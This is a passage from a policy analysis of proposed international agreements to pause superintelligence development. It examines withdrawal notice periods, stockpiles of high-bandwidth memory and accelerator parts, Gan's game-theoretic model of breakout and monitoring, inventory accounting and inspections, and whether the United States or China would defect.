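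The draft does not define ASI-enabling assets, so a departing state could claim that a warehouse of memory does not count. Negotiators could settle this by naming HBM, unpackaged dies and accelerator substrates in the clause.

The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leading figures, has a second version of the text. It keeps the twelve-month period and the duty to remove clusters and equipment, but puts a single international agency in charge of the removal. In the research paper, members of the Executive Council share that job with a technical body. The council starts with only the United States and China and decides by consensus, so if either withdrew, it could apparently veto the arrangements for its own equipment. The website's version seems safer on this point.

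The commentary on production is nearly the same in both versions, and both recommend starting with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the supply chain only as narrow and hard to copy in secret, while the paper adds that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. This matters for stockpiling because foreign sales records would not cover memory made in China.

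Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on a different danger. A country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and start building a data centre for them. Members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

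Finke's notice period therefore protects the state that leaves, while the twelve months protect those that stay. He assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's buildup. If they could monitor outsiders better, they could accept a longer notice period. An agreement could also have two notice periods, a short one when inspectors confirm that an outsider is catching up and a long one in all other cases.

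A large stock of parts can matter more than the difference in notice period between the two proposals. One state in the worked example needs a year to start its memory line, and is assumed here to begin converting its factories only when its notice expires. With four months' notice and no stock, it has the parts for its 100,000th accelerator 27.4 months after giving notice. With twelve months' notice and a full memory stock, it has them after 21.7 months. In this case, negotiators who gave up controls on parts to get the longer notice period would shorten the delay by 5.7 months.

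An expiry date would create a similar problem. Finke prefers an agreement with a fixed term, after which a new organisation sets conditions for relaxing the limits. He warns that developers who did not expect a renewal could spend the end of the term preparing to speed up, and that members might have to widen the restrictions to prevent this. Buying memory would be an obvious way to prepare.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to exit, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries, or data centres in third countries that could seize them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on a similar mechanism in Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040. If the deal broke down, computing capacity built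 under it would be destroyed, for example with kill switches that the rival controls, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

These measures work only on hardware that is already running. A state that builds accelerators from stored memory and processor dies made in its own fab need not include a kill switch or a licence lock. Destroying the declared clusters would make a hidden stock of parts more valuable, because a state that had one could rebuild while its rival waited for parts.

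### How long the others have to respond

Neither notice period is based on a calculation of how long the remaining members need. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides such a calculation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

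If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. Those ideas account for 81 per cent of its progress at first but help less as the gap closes, so a secret effort that begins at the start of the pause takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The follower's own research goes faster later, when it has more computing power. An effort that begins in month 12 catches up in 8.6 months, and one that begins in month 24 takes 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

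In Gan's model the response window is

w = T − ℓ

where T is the follower's catch-up time and ℓ is the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The leader must discover the breakout within this window. (The response window as defined earlier starts only when other states learn of the breakout, so it is shorter.)

Gan then works out how short the window can be before the agreement stops being worthwhile. In the model's units, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month about a secret programme, it catches the programme in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in the race, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

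m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w = 0.383 / w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring can deter cheating and stay below this limit only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. With no delay in restarting, the follower's catch-up time falls to this value 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

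The date is illustrative and depends heavily on the inputs. A restart delay of two months brings it forward to month 10.9, halving the cost of monitoring pushes it back to month 31.8, and doubling that cost rules out the agreement from the first day. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence. Deterrence is also a weak standard in this model. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance still has a 68 per cent chance of going undiscovered until it is too late, and the country refrains only because the gamble isn't quite worth taking.

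The model covers growth in computing power but not parts, though its assumptions allow a rough estimate of what a stockpile would do. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root. If stored parts let the follower double its computing power at once, its own research would go as fast as it otherwise would have six months later. Its catch-up time in month 12 would be what it otherwise would have been in month 18.

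| Start of the secret advance | Catch-up time in Gan's model (months) | Catch-up time if a stock doubles the follower's computing power (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Month 6 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Month 12 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| Month 18 | 7.1 | 5.7 |

Cooperation would then stop being worthwhile at month 12.9 instead of 18.9. A stock that quadrupled the follower's computing power would move that point to month 6.9. The actual effect would be slightly smaller because the state would need about two months to assemble and test the new accelerators.

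A hidden cluster built from stored parts would also be harder to find than misuse of a declared one. In the model, this raises the cost of monitoring, which could damage the agreement more than the extra computing power would.

A ban on making AI chips would remove the growth that shrinks the window. With computing power frozen, catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause, and the follower would need at least a ninefold increase in its computing power to cut that time to 6.89 months. In Gan's example, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would support, so a ninefold increase would bring it to about 15 per cent. Under a freeze, a follower's stock could therefore be small compared with the leader's clusters and still undermine the agreement.

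### Reconciling memory with accelerators

Not every part needs the same control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that strict governance of even one part of the AI value chain can be useful. The minimum rule supports this, since a shortage of memory alone would limit how many accelerators a state could finish. HBM is the best candidate for strict control because it also has few makers and few other uses.

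An agreement could start with declared inventories. Scher and colleagues already want owners to submit a register of their clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days and give 14 days' warning before moving any chips. The same rules could apply to memory. Inspectors would then check each declaration against what the manufacturers had sold and what the packaging plants had used:

missing stacks = opening stock + stacks bought or made − stacks used − closing stock

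In the table's invented example, the agreement lets a state make 300,000 accelerators a year for permitted work, each with eight stacks. The state declares that 75 per cent of its packages work, but 80 per cent actually do.

| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks in storage at the start of the year | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Stacks bought or made | 3,400,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Working accelerators | 300,000 | 300,000 |
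| Packages started | 400,000 | 375,000 |
| Stacks used | 3,200,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Stacks in storage at the end of the year | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Each year the state shows inspectors 600,000 stacks and hides the other 200,000, and its declared accounts balance exactly. After five years it has a million hidden stacks, enough for 100,000 working accelerators at its real yield. Estimates of Huawei's packaging yield differ by more than five percentage points, so outsiders would have no good grounds for calling the declared yield a lie.

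Inspectors should count the failed packages instead of trusting the reported yield. This state claims 100,000 failures but has only 75,000 failed packages. Inspectors could require the packaging plant to keep every failed package for them to count. They would X-ray a sample to check that the memory was inside, then watch all the packages being destroyed. The state could fake failed packages with defective memory stacks, but each would need eight, so inspectors should also count the memory plant's rejects.

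Even a careful count leaves some error. At the 1 per cent tolerance in the American export rule of December 2024, the error in this example could reach 32,000 stacks a year, or 160,000 over five years, enough for 16,000 accelerators.

Honest mistakes should sometimes leave too many stacks and sometimes too few. If the two were equally likely, five straight years of shortages would happen by chance only 1 time in 32. Inspectors should therefore add up the discrepancies over several years, even when each year's discrepancy is within the tolerance.

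**Domestic memory plants** are harder to check. Suppose a new plant starts enough wafers for 4 million stacks and declares a yield of 25 per cent, or 1 million good stacks. If the true yield is 30 per cent, it has 1.2 million and could hide 200,000, a fifth of its declared output. CXMT's reported HBM yield of 20 to 30 per cent suggests these figures are realistic for a plant learning the process. Inspectors would have to watch the final tests, because wafer counts are a poor guide to the number of good stacks.

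An estimate of the stock held when an agreement begins could be wrong by far more than any later count. Estimates of Huawei's remaining high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025 range from 0.6 to 7.2 million stacks, a difference large enough for 660,000 working accelerators at an 80 per cent yield. Finished chips should be easier to trace, yet Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owns them. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could provide the same records for HBM, although memory that had passed through several intermediaries would still be hard to trace.

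### Caps, seals and searches

Once inspectors have a reliable count, members can set a limit. The simplest would be a number of weeks' supply for permitted production. In the example, one month's supply is about 267,000 stacks, enough for 27,000 working accelerators, and three months' supply is enough for 80,000. This allowance grows with the permitted industry, so a country that made ten times as many accelerators could legally store ten times as much memory. Members would do better to add a fixed maximum that takes each state's factories into account.

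Anything above the cap could go into sealed storage. The North Korean fuel rods showed that a seal inside the owner's territory gives a warning but hardly any delay. Storage in another country would give both warning and delay, if the host were willing to refuse delivery. Scher and colleagues mention a third-country option for data centres, but it would suit memory better. A few cubic metres of stacks are much easier to move than a data centre, and the owner loses nothing by keeping spare memory abroad until a plant needs it.

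Inspectors would have a harder job with parts than with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could immediately start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. The same approach would work for a declared memory warehouse. An undeclared one would be much harder to find, because most physical detection methods rely on detecting heavy power use and heat, and stored memory uses no power and gives off no heat. To find it, inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and espionage.

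A tip-off would also have to lead to a quick search. The draft's dispute procedure gives a member five days to explain a suspicious situation, which is enough time to move a stock that fits in a van. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions need consensus. Read literally, the consensus rule would let the United States or China block a search of its own warehouses. Scher and colleagues probably don't intend that, since they want each country to verify the other's compliance independently, but a final text should rule it out.

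### Secrecy and ordinary buffer stocks

Companies would reasonably object that this accounting exposes their secrets. Packaging yield is the most useful figure for inspectors and also one of the most sensitive, and counting failed packages reveals it even if inspectors never ask for it. Disclosure would also put China at a strategic disadvantage, because the American government could use accurate yields to judge how well its export controls were working.

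Inspectors could keep the raw figures confidential and tell members only whether the accounts balance. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and that the agency still publishes detailed reports. This arrangement would probably satisfy a memory manufacturer, but it might not satisfy a government that suspects some inspectors of working for a rival's intelligence service. Technical secrets are less of a problem, because inspectors can count sealed stacks without learning how the factory makes them.

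A stronger objection is that manufacturers need stocks for ordinary reasons. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that AI companies have consistently wanted to expand faster than their supply chains allow, and that chip production was overtaking power as their tightest constraint. A company that has had such a shortage has good reason to keep spare memory. New HBM also takes more than two quarters to make, so a manager could reasonably ask for six months' supply. In the example above, that is 1.6 million stacks, enough for 160,000 working accelerators.

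An agreement that cut the demand for AI chips would weaken this case, since shortages should become rarer. Where they still occurred, a supplier abroad could hold the buffer and guarantee delivery while the agreement was in force. This would protect a company against shortages caused by high demand, but not against an embargo. A government that insisted on keeping the buffer at home would be showing that it was worried about an embargo or planning to provoke one. The arrangement would not work for memory made at home, which is another reason to store any surplus from domestic plants abroad.

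### Stocks as insurance

A government might openly say that it wants the stock as insurance, because it would need to restore its own computing capacity quickly if a rival left the agreement. Gan's model gives this argument some support. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the critical window is 6.89 months, so the leader can tolerate a delay of no more than 5.1 months in restarting. If the leader needed new accelerators and had to make the memory for them first, it would miss that limit. With all the parts in storage, it could have its first new accelerators after about two months.

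However, the leader in the model still has its existing clusters and can restart without new hardware. Stockpiling parts as insurance matters much more if an agreement has dismantled or disabled those clusters. But a stockpile that helps one country respond to a breakout would also help the other break out. Gan describes this as a security dilemma, in which a country's efforts to protect itself provoke a response that leaves both worse off.

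*The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP, treats the memory and dies that Huawei stored before the American controls as part of a pattern of export control failures. Huawei presumably saw them as insurance against losing its suppliers. An inspector who found a similar warehouse under an AI agreement could not tell from its contents why the parts were stored.

The members could instead keep a shared reserve of parts in a neutral country and release it to the others if one member left. The release would have to follow automatically from a withdrawal notice or an inspectors' finding, because a consensus vote would give the departing state a veto. The reserve would not help if the members disagreed about whether a breakout had occurred. They would also have to update it regularly to match the accelerators they could make. But it would remove the best excuse for a national stock, and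 a state that rejected it would have to explain why.

### Would a frightened government defect?

Some people doubt that any of this would be necessary. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter proposed going further by destroying chip factories and the machines used to build them, so that the industry would take 10 to 20 years to recover. The commenter argued that if the world were willing to do that, the American and Chinese governments would both be too afraid of AI to run a secret project. The commenter also thought spies would be more than 70 per cent likely to discover such a project, which would then very likely be bombed.

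Another participant replied that each country could still gain power by building AI somewhat more capable than was good for everyone. If governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then be tempted to exceed it.

Gan's example assumes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one country secretly advances, compared with 10 per cent if both comply. Cheating is then worth 3.2 and cooperation 2.5. If a government believed that the risk from a secret advance was above 34 per cent, cooperation would be worth more, and the government would comply without any monitoring. The commenter is therefore right about a reckless attempt to build superintelligence, if leaders believe it is that dangerous. But the reply is right about smaller steps, since a government could believe that going slightly beyond the limit carried much less risk.

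Dismantling the industry would also make a hidden stock more valuable. Another reply in the same discussion noted that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little strategically under Plan A, where declared computing capacity is huge, but might matter a lot in a world that had given up its chips. A warehouse with memory and dies for 100,000 accelerators could then be among the world's most valuable military assets.

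The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American national security think tank, argues instead that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It says Beijing knows that American companies will generally have to obey the rules, while the Communist Party will make sure that Chinese companies do not. It compares this with Germany's conduct after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

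Those precedents show that governments sometimes cheat, but they are weak evidence that the Chinese government has already decided to. The point about enforcement is stronger, because whistleblowers, courts and journalists have more freedom in the United States than in China, which would make a secret American stockpile harder to hide. That is a reason to demand intrusive inspections, though they would have to apply to both countries.

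The argument about defection is also incomplete, because a government can buy memory without deciding to leave. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it could apparently do so legally. Buying early is cheap for a major state. Leaders who sincerely feared superintelligence might still pay for a stock to keep their options open, and their successors might be less afraid.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that both governments could reasonably fear losing control of AI, but expects them to go on disagreeing about who keeps the technological lead and who inspects sites linked to the military. Either government could easily keep a small store of memory on a military base, where foreign inspectors would have the most trouble getting in.
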